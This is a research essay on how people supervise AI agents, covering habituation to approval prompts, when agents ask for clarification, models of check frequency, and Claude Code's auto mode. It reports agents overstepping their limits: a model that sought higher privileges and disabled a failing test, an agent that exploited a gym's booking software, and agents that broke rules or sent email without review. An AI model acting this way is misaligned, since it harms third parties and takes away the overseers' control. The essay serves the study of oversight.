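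Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower problem in her 1983 article "Ironies of Automation". As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the more an automated system can do, the more the operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline. The operator is then least prepared to step in when it matters most. For example, a developer who has not written a database migration for a year may read the agent's migration command carefully and still not see that it will destroy data.

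Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is already happening with AI agents, and that supervising them wears down the skills needed to do it. Their evidence of lasting damage is still limited. It includes developers' accounts of losing focus and early findings that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity. Neither shows that people catch fewer mistakes after supervising a coding agent for a year.

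They also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired users may approve anything that reads smoothly. If a company treats those approvals as evidence that its agent did well, further training could reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Users would then find it even harder to spot problems. This remains a hypothesis, but it is another reason not to treat a 97% approval rate as a measure of quality.

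### A month with partial automation

Driving a partially automated car is similar to supervising an agent. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver is supposed to watch the road and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American road-safety organisation, and MIT's AgeLab ran two studies that each followed a group of drivers for about a month. IIHS describes both in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

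*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports on 29 volunteers who drove a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist for a month. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than when they drove unassisted. The researchers analysed them in three groups of 10, 10 and 9 drivers. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month, and the third was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. The groups had different software versions and the recruitment criteria changed partway through, so the study can't show why their habits developed differently.

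The other study followed 14 people as they drove a Tesla with Autopilot. None had used partial automation before. If the steering wheel sensor detected no hands for a short time, the car showed a reminder, which the driver could dismiss by nudging the wheel. Over a little more than 12,000 miles, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. Between the first and fourth weeks, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while cases where the warnings escalated because the driver responded too slowly fell by 64%.

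The drivers seemed to have become more attentive if judged only by their responses to the reminders, but they also spent more of the time around each reminder looking away from the road, doing something else or driving with both hands off the wheel. They had learned how the reminder worked and could satisfy it with less effort. A developer who clicks "allow" within a second of every prompt may also have learned to get past the prompts with less effort.

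With only 14 drivers, one person can have a large effect on the results. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 times the car locked someone out of Autopilot for the rest of a trip. Driving also differs from supervising an agent, because a driver may have only seconds to prevent a crash, while a developer can undo most bad edits later. But unlike the published Claude Code figures, the studies followed the same people over time and observed where their attention went.

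### Watching closely and still missing danger

If experienced users become habituated to permission prompts, they will read them less carefully, but it is unclear from this how often they will interrupt an agent once the prompts are gone. If they become complacent, they will also watch the agent's work less, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim that experienced users monitor actively. But people can watch less and still interrupt more often if longer turns or harder tasks give them more reasons to step in.

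Users can also miss dangerous actions while watching closely for other problems. Developers mostly step in to get the result they want, and a dangerous command may not affect that result. The shop developer might stop the agent as soon as it rewrites the wrong file, yet miss a command that sends her customer list to an outside server if the agent still fixes the rounding error.

Dangerous actions are probably too rare for the interruption rate to show whether people catch them. If one turn in a thousand contained a dangerous action, stopping all of those turns instead of none would raise experienced users' interruption rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. The rise from 5% to 9% could therefore occur whether users catch nearly all dangerous actions or none.

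In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of the 107 respondents (74 people) said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 33.6% (36 people) said they had become less careful with prompts. At least three people must therefore have reported both, and as many as 36 could have.

A direct test would plant simulated dangerous actions in sessions with auto-approve on and compare how often newcomers and experienced users stop them. If experienced users stopped more, that would mean they monitor for danger as well as for the quality of the work. If they interrupted more overall but stopped fewer of the planted actions, they would show both active monitoring and declining vigilance.

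### Making the approver give reasons

Mitchell and colleagues propose that products should make people think before they approve. With pre-commitment, the user records her own view before she sees what the agent recommends. At high-stakes moments, a reasoning probe requires her to answer a question such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?"

For example, a product could ask the shop developer what she expects a command to delete, so that she can't approve it with a reflexive click. If she writes "the temporary test files" and then sees that the command names the folder of customer orders, she has a good chance of noticing the mismatch. The question can also help people who don't understand the command, because they may realise they can't answer it.

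Answering a question at every prompt would add ten minutes to a session with 40 prompts, if each answer took 15 seconds. Asking only about the two riskiest commands would add half a minute, but something would first have to identify them. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Users who find the questions annoying may switch on auto-approve and lose the ordinary prompts as well.

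People could also get used to the questions and type the same few words every time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and doesn't test the proposal on people who supervise agents. Researchers could test it fairly by planting a dangerous command, having a randomly chosen half of the developers answer a question before approving, and comparing how many dangerous and harmless commands each group refused. If the question raised refusals of dangerous commands from 13.6% to 25%, a study would need about 185 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

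Employers could also use planted errors routinely. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers could offer a reviewer who misses one a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. People may also learn to recognise the tests instead of the dangers, much as the Tesla drivers learned to answer the reminder without watching the road.

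## When should an agent ask, and when should a person check?

Users don't have to catch every problem themselves, because an agent can also stop and ask. Anthropic sorted half a million Claude Code sessions by complexity and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users' interruptions rose less steeply. The software company Cosmic reports in a blog post about the study that, on the most complex goals, Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%.

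If Cosmic's figures are right, they also help explain why experienced users interrupt more. These users interrupt about 9% of turns across all their work, more than the average user does on the hardest tasks. A newcomer who switched to only the hardest category of tasks would go from interrupting 5% of turns to about 7%, so harder tasks probably explain no more than half of the rise. But the category is broad, and experienced users may bring the hardest work within it.

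### Why Claude Code stops

Anthropic had Claude analyse a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reasons for stopping were:

- to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to ask for missing credentials, tokens or access (12%)
- to get approval or confirmation before acting (11%)

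Only some of these stops require the agent to recognise that it is unsure. A missing password stops even an overconfident agent. Some of the stops to offer a choice between approaches may come from Plan Mode, Claude Code's planning feature. Users interrupted for many reasons, most often to supply context or corrections.

Claude asks more often on complex tasks, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it has "some calibration about its own uncertainty". A well-calibrated agent would ask more on complex tasks, because it is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. But an agent that asked at random would also ask more, because complex tasks involve more decisions. If it had a 1% chance of asking at each decision, it would ask in about 8% of turns with 8 decisions and 17% of turns with 18.

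Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Usage records don't show when a question was needed, so they aren't enough to judge whether Claude asks at the right times. Researchers can test this by removing necessary information from a task and seeing whether the agent asks for it.

### Tests with known gaps

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) did this with 300 software and database tasks. Human experts put three to five gaps in each task. In one, the agent had to count "quick" pit stops in motor races without being told how quick they had to be. The agent could ask questions of a simulated person, a language model that answered only questions about the gaps.

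Recall is the share of gaps that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that were about a gap. Trinh and colleagues combine them into one score:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks about everything scores poorly. For example, one that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, which gives it a score of 14.5%.

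Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the four models on the database tasks, with 61% recall and 54% precision. It solved 91% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the information, but 39% when it had to ask. On the software tasks, no model found more than 36% of the gaps or solved more than 9.4% of the tasks. Missed gaps add up quickly, since an agent with a 61% chance of finding each gap will find all four in a task only 14% of the time.

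An agent that doesn't ask is more likely to fail on these tasks than on ordinary requests, which often have a sensible default. Trinh and colleagues kept only gaps that an agent couldn't fill by searching or guessing. The results still show that an agent can ask fairly often and miss much of what it needs to know.

#### Agents rarely ask about the rules

Whether an agent should ask also depends on what information is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 tasks with full instructions and again with part of the instructions vague or missing. The agents combined five models with four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated the benefit of asking by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the average result under full instructions.

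| Missing information | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Estimated gain from the agents' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 24.1 points |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 9.6 points |
| The rules on what the agent may do | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2 points |

When the rules were missing, agents finished as many tasks as they did with full instructions, but broke the rules in almost every run. The violations are partly a result of the scoring, because an agent can't knowingly obey a rule it hasn't been given. But agents could have asked what they were allowed to touch, and they rarely did. A missing rule doesn't block the work the way a missing goal does, so it prompts fewer questions. This is a serious weakness for oversight, because users most need an agent to ask when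 it is about to do something they would have forbidden.

How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents asked in 26.6% of underspecified runs with a harness called NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. The number of questions therefore partly reflects the harness, so it would be a mistake to credit or blame the model alone.

#### Carrying on after the evidence is in

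Agents also continue when they have good evidence that they can't succeed. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took solvable repair tasks and broke the environment in twelve ways, such as by making the source files read-only. They marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know what was wrong, which was on average about the eighth of 80 allowed steps.

In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had found by the fifth step that only someone with higher privileges could restore its access to the files. It kept trying to write to them, tried to gain those privileges itself, disabled the failing test, and stopped only when it ran out of steps.

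Across eight models, agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, yet they used up their budget in about a third. Every unsafe request detected in these experiments came after the agent had enough evidence. More information would not have helped, because the agents already had enough and didn't act on it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports a similar gap in question answering, where language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it.

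Chen and colleagues gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person and told them that leaving a task unfinished was acceptable. The share of runs that exhausted their budget then fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with an unsafe request after the evidence was available fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. But one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, hardly used the tool, and some agents gave up on problems that would have cleared on a retry. In 35.7% of the handoffs, the agent only partly described what it had done and tested, so the person taking over would have had to work out the rest.

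### When an answer still helps

An agent that asks for missing information too late can gain little from the answer. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld part of the instructions and supplied it at different points in the run. In short tasks that required several tools, agents that learned the missing goal a tenth of the way through succeeded in at least one of three attempts 78% of the time. This fell to 44% when they learned it halfway through, close to the 40% for agents that never learned it. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly.

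Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer after the midpoint of a task does more harm than no answer, but their coding results don't support this. Agents in the coding tasks succeeded 71% of the time when they learned the goal nine tenths of the way through, compared with 46% when they never learned it. Each figure is imprecise because it comes from only about 20 combinations of task and model. Perhaps agents can rework code more easily than they can reverse other actions.

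The researchers also let three models from late 2025 ask questions whenever they chose in 300 simulated office sessions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session, and Claude 50%. Claude completed more tasks than GPT-5.2 (11% against 3%) despite asking less often, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute this to its questions.

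But agents can't ask everything at the start. When Trinh and colleagues took away Claude Opus 4.6's tools for exploring the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%, because many gaps become visible only during the work. A sensible agent would confirm the goal before it starts and raise other questions as they come up.

### Training agents to ask

If developers rewarded an agent for every question, it would learn to ask needless ones. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, found that excess questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, partly because the answers give the agent irrelevant material to consider.

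*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) instead rewards a question according to how much the user's reply helps. A separate, fixed model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply, and the reward is

log [P(correct answer | with reply) / P(correct answer | without reply)]

The reward is log 4, or about 1.39, if the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, and zero if the reply doesn't change it. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies a related idea to agents that use tools, which should ask only when they expect the answer to reduce their uncertainty about the user's goal and improve their next actions.

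Training seems to help agents ask better questions, at least in tests. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on a reward based on Ask-F1. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between software and database work. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. When the test also included clear instructions, it chose correctly between asking and answering in 83.95% of cases. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed considerably in accuracy, so asking often is weak evidence of good judgement.

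*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) shows why calibration matters. A small model keeps estimating its chance of success and hands over to a stronger model when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty for doing so. The same rule could apply to asking a person. As an invented example, suppose success earns 10 points, asking a question loses 1 point, and help raises the chance of success to 95%. An agent with a 50% chance on its own should ask, since help adds an expected 4.5 points. If it wrongly believes its chance is 90%, it will expect help to add only 0.5 points and will carry on without asking. Because an overconfident agent can follow the rule correctly and still fail to ask, somebody else has to check its work.

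### How often a person should check

A simple model shows the trade-off between checking too often and too rarely. It is an illustration, not a description of real users. Suppose that a check costs c, each step goes wrong with probability p, and an unnoticed error wastes r per step until the next check. If the user checks every k steps, each step's share of the checking cost is c/k. An error happens on average about halfway between two checks and so wastes around k/2 steps of work. The total cost per step is about

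c/k + prk/2

The cost is lowest where its slope, −c/k² + pr/2, equals zero, which gives

k = √(2c/(pr))

With c = 1, r = 1 and p = 0.02, the user should check every 10 steps, for a loss of 0.2 per step. If the agent improves until p = 0.005, she should check every 20 steps. An agent that makes a quarter as many errors therefore needs half as many checks.

Checking every step of the less reliable agent would take 1.01 units of effort per step, five times as much as checking every tenth. So a user who turns off permission prompts for work that is easy to undo may be making a good decision if she still checks at intervals. Experience could lengthen the best interval if clearer instructions lower p, or shorten it if faster reading lowers c.

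The model also assumes that a check always finds the error. If each check has only a 50% chance of finding it, an error lasts for about one extra interval, and the best spacing in the first example falls from 10 steps to about 6. But people may pay less attention when they have to check more often, as Anthropic's testers seemed to do late in their sessions, so adding checks could make each one less reliable. The formula doesn't account for this.

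### Testing intermediate checks with people

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) builds and tests a more detailed model. The researchers first watched eight people use agents. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check the result. When something was wrong, participants usually went back through the agent's steps from the beginning, found the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest.

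The model counts the time for each of these activities. Let i be the last step that the user has verified, j the step after which she checks next, and q the chance that each step is right. One mistake spoils every later step. If m is the first wrong step, and every step takes the same time, the expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = t_confirm + q^(j−i) V(j) + Σ q^(m−i−1) (1−q) [(m−i) t_diagnose + t_correct + (j−m+1) t_redo + V(m−1)]

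where the sum runs from m = i+1 to j, and V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) over all possible next checks. The first term is the time for the check itself. The second covers the case where everything is right and the user moves on from j. The sum covers every place where the first mistake could be, with the time to find it, correct it, redo the spoiled steps and finish the task from there. A program starts from the last step, where the remaining time is zero, and works backwards to find the best schedule.

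In a simulated image-editing task with 16 steps, the model's recommended schedule has a check after nearly every step when steps succeed 70% of the time or less, and a single check at the end when they succeed 99% of the time. If some steps are more error-prone than others, the schedule has more checks around those steps.

#### What the experiment found

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks scheduled using the model and once with a single check at the end. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the schedules were based on an assumed accuracy of 87.5% to 93% per step.

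Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. With these checks, people finished about 29% faster when the mistake came early and 2% faster when it came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when it came late, because the earlier checks had found nothing and little work was left to redo.

The average time saved by intermediate checks probably overstates their benefit in ordinary use, because the agent made a mistake in every trial in the comparison. At the study's success rates, about a third of runs would contain no mistake, and checks would only slow those down. Participants also had nothing else to do while the agent worked, which took up 78% of the total time. A developer who answers email in the meantime loses less time when the agent has to redo something, but more each time she has to return for a check.

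People were unreliable judges of when to check, too. Participants wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed easy, and many thought shopping was trivial, although the agent had its lowest success rate per step on shopping tasks. Users who decide for themselves when to check may therefore check least on tasks where they underestimate the agent's errors.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Both models treat a mistake as lost time, which makes them unsuitable for irreversible harm. Suppose that an action has a probability p of causing an immediate loss L, such as deleting the only copy of a database. A check three steps later can't recover the data, and neither can a check one step later. The expected loss, pL, is the same for every value of k, so the only useful check is one before the action. If the person approving it always spots the danger, approval is worth its cost whenever

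pL > c

If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a loss equivalent to 3,000 minutes of work, the expected loss is 3 minutes, so a one-minute check is worthwhile. For an edit that would take 20 minutes to redo, the expected loss at the same error rate is about one second.

However, people often approve dangerous actions. If they refuse only a share h of them, the condition becomes phL > c. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6%. At that rate, the one-minute check would prevent an expected loss of only 0.4 minutes, so it would no longer be worth making, even with the database at stake. Prior approval protects people only if they read what they approve, so prompts need to be rare and clear.

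Prompts could be rare if products asked only about irreversible actions. On Anthropic's public API, 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, which would mean one prompt for every 125 actions. Many developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical or security-sensitive code. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. The agent should not decide when those checks apply, because agents rarely ask when they don't know the rules.

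## Does the pattern hold outside programming?

No one has yet shown that the pattern holds outside programming. Studies of other kinds of work suggest that people give agents plenty of freedom there too, and that they object strongly to some of what the agents do with it. But no study of such work has measured whether the same people interrupt an agent more often as they gain experience, which is half of the Claude Code pattern.

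### Code is unusually easy to check

A developer can run an agent's code, compare it with the old version, and restore the old version if the new one fails. Anthropic cites this as one reason its findings may not carry over to other fields. In law, medicine or finance, checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it, so trust may grow more slowly or people may supervise agents differently. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, also describes AI output in software development as comparatively easy to verify.

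Suppose a lawyer asks an agent for a memo on whether a client can break a lease. She can quickly confirm that the cited cases exist, but she has to repeat much of the research to find out whether the agent missed a case that goes the other way. No test fails when the memo is wrong, and she may learn of the mistake only when the other side's lawyer points it out.

When each check costs more, she may delegate less or supervise less, and slower growth of trust describes only the first. In the simple model of how often to check, the best interval for an agent that errs in 2% of steps was 10 steps. If each check cost 16 times as much, the best interval would be 40 steps, and the total cost would rise from 0.2 to 0.8 per step. If the agent still saves her more than 0.8 per step, she should use it and check a quarter as often. Otherwise, she should do the work herself.

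How easy code is to check also depends on who checks it. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, cite a study by Virk and Liu in which people who couldn't program often missed critical flaws in AI-generated code analyses, even after being warned that the AI makes mistakes. People who lack expertise in a task may still have to rely on the agent. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), the participant least comfortable with delegating was a designer who lacked expertise in the task. "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it," the designer said. "But I need to."

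Sometimes a user can easily check an agent's result but not how the agent got it. The Indian Express reported in August 2026 on an Australian man who had asked his agent to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. By his account, it exploited vulnerabilities in the gym's software, booked classes weeks before bookings opened, and removed someone ahead of him from the list.

### Agents that other companies built

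Anthropic's broadest evidence comes from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls on its public API. Claude classified each call from its context. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most.

Coding agents tend to make many calls per task, so coding may account for half of the calls but a smaller share of the work. If a coding task took ten times as many calls as any other task (an invented ratio), half of the calls would come from only 9% of the tasks. Agents may therefore do more outside programming than the sample suggests.

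About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. The 0.8% of actions that looked irreversible amount to about 8,000 calls in the sample.

Anthropic reports human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, but treats these figures as upper bounds. Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, a transcript may contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating it.

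The share of calls without a person is therefore the more reliable figure, at least about 13% on the simplest tasks and 33% on complex ones. If Claude recognised only 80% of such calls (another invented figure), the true shares would be 16% and 41%, and human involvement would be 84% and 59%. The gap between simple and complex tasks could also be narrower than it looks, if Claude missed such calls more often on simple tasks. The upper bound on human involvement covers only what Claude could see, so it leaves out any company staff who review an agent's work later, outside the API.

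Anthropic sees a pattern in the API data similar to the one in Claude Code, but the resemblance is slight. The API figures compare tasks and can't show change with experience, because Anthropic can't measure how long someone has been using an agent on the API. They also include no count of interruptions. They may provide little evidence about work outside programming, since Anthropic doesn't split the 87% and 67% by field, and its examples of simple and complex tasks, such as editing a line of code and writing a compiler, all come from software.

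Anthropic did have Claude score the calls for autonomy and risk on scales from 1 to 10, and it published the averages for some groups of similar actions. Several are far from programming:

| What the agents did | Average autonomy | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Traded cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sent meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Watched email and alerted people to urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
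| Responded to fire emergencies and gave safety information | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Retrieved patients' medical records on request | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moved reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Anthropic picked these groups for their high autonomy or high risk, so we can't conclude from them that people allow less freedom where more is at stake. A low autonomy score doesn't necessarily reflect caution either, since an agent that fetches a record when asked is following an instruction. Some of the actions may be simulated, and Anthropic can't tell whether the trades really happened. Still, the scores suggest that some agents outside programming already work with little direction, including in finance, where Anthropic expects trust to develop slowly.

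### What people hand to a browser agent

In the largest study of everyday delegation, *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) analysed the use of Comet between 9 July and 22 October 2025. Comet is a web browser from Perplexity with an agent that can fill in forms, send emails and make purchases. The researchers counted a request as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, which excluded ordinary web searches.

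The researchers classified every agentic request from a random sample of 100,000 of the agent's users. Productivity tasks such as editing documents and managing accounts made up 36% of requests, learning and research 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. Personal use accounted for 55% of requests. The most common tasks were help with course exercises (9%), summarising research (7%) and creating or editing documents (7%). In many of these tasks, the user can check the result before relying on it.

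The study can't show which tasks people were unwilling to hand over, and its users were early adopters. Comet was at first available only to people on a $200-a-month subscription and some from a waiting list. This group was 4.3% of users but made 18.9% of agentic requests, nine times as many per person as those who joined when Comet opened to everyone. Much of that gap arose because the first group had access for 105 days of the study and the last for only 20. Per day of access, the ratio is about 1.7. People in digital technology were also the largest occupational group, with 30% of agentic requests, even though Comet is a general-purpose browser.

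Yang and colleagues followed individual users over time, so their work is the closest thing to a long-term study of agents outside programming. Users mostly stayed with the same topic from one request to the next, but over the whole period requests shifted from travel and media towards productivity, learning and careers. If the later tasks were harder, this would resemble one possible reason experienced developers interrupt more. However, the researchers did not track how users supervised the agents.

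Comet couldn't show the rise in automatic approval anyway, because its users have no approval prompts to switch off. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, it runs on its own once started, without the approval steps that ChatGPT Agent has for sensitive operations. Perplexity, where five of the study's six authors work, may be able to check for the rise in interventions by comparing how often people stop the agent in their fifth request and in their fiftieth.

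### Students who regretted an email

Pochampally and colleagues studied supervision directly. In a 45-minute session, 20 students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, for five everyday tasks with fake documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several questions, including how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

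| Task, in order | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | **4.65** |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Pick the right file to submit and check for missing materials | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

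All 20 students objected to the agent sending the email without showing it to them first, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One, P18, had told the agent to send the email once it was written, yet still thought a guardrail should have held it back for review. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning that the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without further authorisation. A milder form appeared in the scheduling task, where 8 of the 20 were surprised that the agent had saved a file they hadn't asked for.

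The researchers conclude that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone aren't enough. The submission task had the highest stakes, but the students' ratings were close to those for finding a deadline. However, the two tasks are hard to compare because the agent only recommended a file for submission and left the final step to the student. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so part of the drop in trust may reflect the quality of the email. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differed in too many ways to isolate one cause.

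How much control the students wanted in this study depended on the task, not on experience. Their wish to be asked first rose sharply for the email and fell back for the next task. So one unwelcome surprise didn't make them want to approve everything, unlike the cautious user in Bashir and colleagues' model, who returns to checking every round after a failure. But the next task only called for a recommendation. A second email would have been a better test, and so would varying the order of the tasks, which was the same for every student.

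The tasks did not involve programming, but the students were all studying computer science. Pochampally and colleagues expect less technical people to be at least as cautious. That is plausible, though people who know less about what an agent can do might fail to see the danger.

Everyday users of OpenClaw also have trouble with supervision. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 73,093 first-person Reddit posts by what mattered to the writer, such as autonomy or privacy, and by whether the agent had supported it. The agent had usually supported what mattered to users when they described what it delivered, but mostly hadn't when they described supervising it. People may be quicker to write about supervision when it goes wrong, and the analysis doesn't separate new users from experienced ones.

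### Permission to share personal data

An experiment on data permissions is more relevant to automatic approval. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues (a different team from the one that surveyed developers) recruited 205 Americans to train an imaginary assistant and analysed 203 people's answers. For each piece of data the assistant asked to pass to an app, people could choose to share it always, share it once, refuse once or never share it. In 5 of the 20 permission questions, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need.

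Almost all participants (95.1%) chose "always share" at least once. That figure could easily be high, since they had many chances to choose it and no real data was at stake. Across all decisions, they chose it about a third of the time. They chose it much more often for entertainment (55.6% of decisions) than for finance (22.2%).

People seemed more cautious when the assistant made mistakes. In questions where the assistant asked only for what it needed, 82.8% of people chose "always share" at least once, compared with 74.4% in questions with unnecessary requests. This compares two sets of questions, not the same people before and after a mistake, so it can't show that a mistake made anyone more careful later.

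The fall could even be due to the number of questions, because there were apparently 15 of the first kind and only 5 of the second. Someone with a 10% chance of choosing "always share" on each question would have a 79% chance of choosing it at least once in 15 questions, but only a 41% chance in 5. The "never share" answers are better evidence, because the proportion of people who chose that option at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8% even though they had fewer opportunities. Many of them evidently noticed that some requests were unnecessary.

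Participants still shared unnecessary items about 38% of the time when they recognised them as unnecessary, but about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the assistant needed them. Ease of checking matters here too, because someone who can't tell what information a tax app needs won't know which requests to refuse.

Wu, Yang and colleagues also found that people who knew AI tools better and used them more often were more willing to share data. This fits the rise in automatic approval among Claude Code users. However, the researchers questioned each person only once, and people who are relaxed about their data may have used AI more to begin with.

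### Nobody has followed the same people

Some observers expect people outside programming to loosen their control over agents with time. Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor at Wharton, told The Indian Express that consumers' reluctance to delegate should ease as they gain experience with agents. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) warns that users may get used to the agent's summaries and stop checking the intermediate steps. Neither source offers data on individuals, and neither prediction covers whether people would interrupt agents more often.

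No preprint from 2026 appears to follow the same non-programmers over months and record how they supervise an agent. Of the two closest, *A Life of Its Own* (2026) interviewed ten people who had built or modified AI companions, six of whom had no prior programming experience, but only once each. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) repeatedly measured trust and the wish to delegate, but within a single session. People were more willing to delegate when their trust was above their own average, which supports a link between trust and intended reliance.

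*Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition–Affect–Conation Framework* (2026) surveyed experienced users once and calls for longer studies. Research on specialists has the same gap. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that help run computer networks, found no study focused mainly on how people's work with such an agent changes over time.

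Such a study is technically possible. For *VisionClaw* (2026), four researchers wore smart glasses connected to an OpenClaw agent while they cooked, shopped and commuted in February and March 2026. The system kept timestamped logs of their voice commands and the agent's tool calls. Similar logs from a larger group outside the research team could show whether people learn to interrupt the agent more often or just stop watching it.

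## Can a person still step in when nobody approves each step?

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In auto mode, software approves or blocks the agent's actions, so a user who wants to prevent a mistake usually has to notice it and stop the agent herself. Many users had already turned off most of their permission prompts before the change.

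### How users had already removed the prompts

Claude Code users who wanted fewer permission prompts could run the agent in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what it can reach, or turn off every prompt. Anthropic considers the sandbox safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring, and the other option unsafe in most situations. Many people instead wrote rules that exempted whole classes of command. By June 2026, Anthropic found the following:

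| What users had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Written a rule allowing shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| – the rule allowed any shell command | 5% |
| – the rule allowed an interpreter, such as Python | 43% |
| Bypassed the prompts, or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Started with prompts off | 25% of interactive sessions |

If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, about 1.5% of users had only narrower rules. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. At that pace, it would have reached 56% to 60% by the time the default changed.

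The 62% covers anyone who ever took one of those steps, even if they only clicked "don't ask again" once for a harmless command. The 25% is closer to everyday practice because it counts sessions, but it still overstates how much people approved because of rules such as those for Python.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff, who use its coding agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with the word "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts Codex with no restrictions.

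### Software as the approver

Auto mode came out as a research preview in March 2026 and reached all Claude Code users in July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Hall's *PSA* (2026) on the news site 9to5Mac. Users who had chosen another default might see a one-time question about switching. Enterprise customers and those who use Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider still had to opt in.

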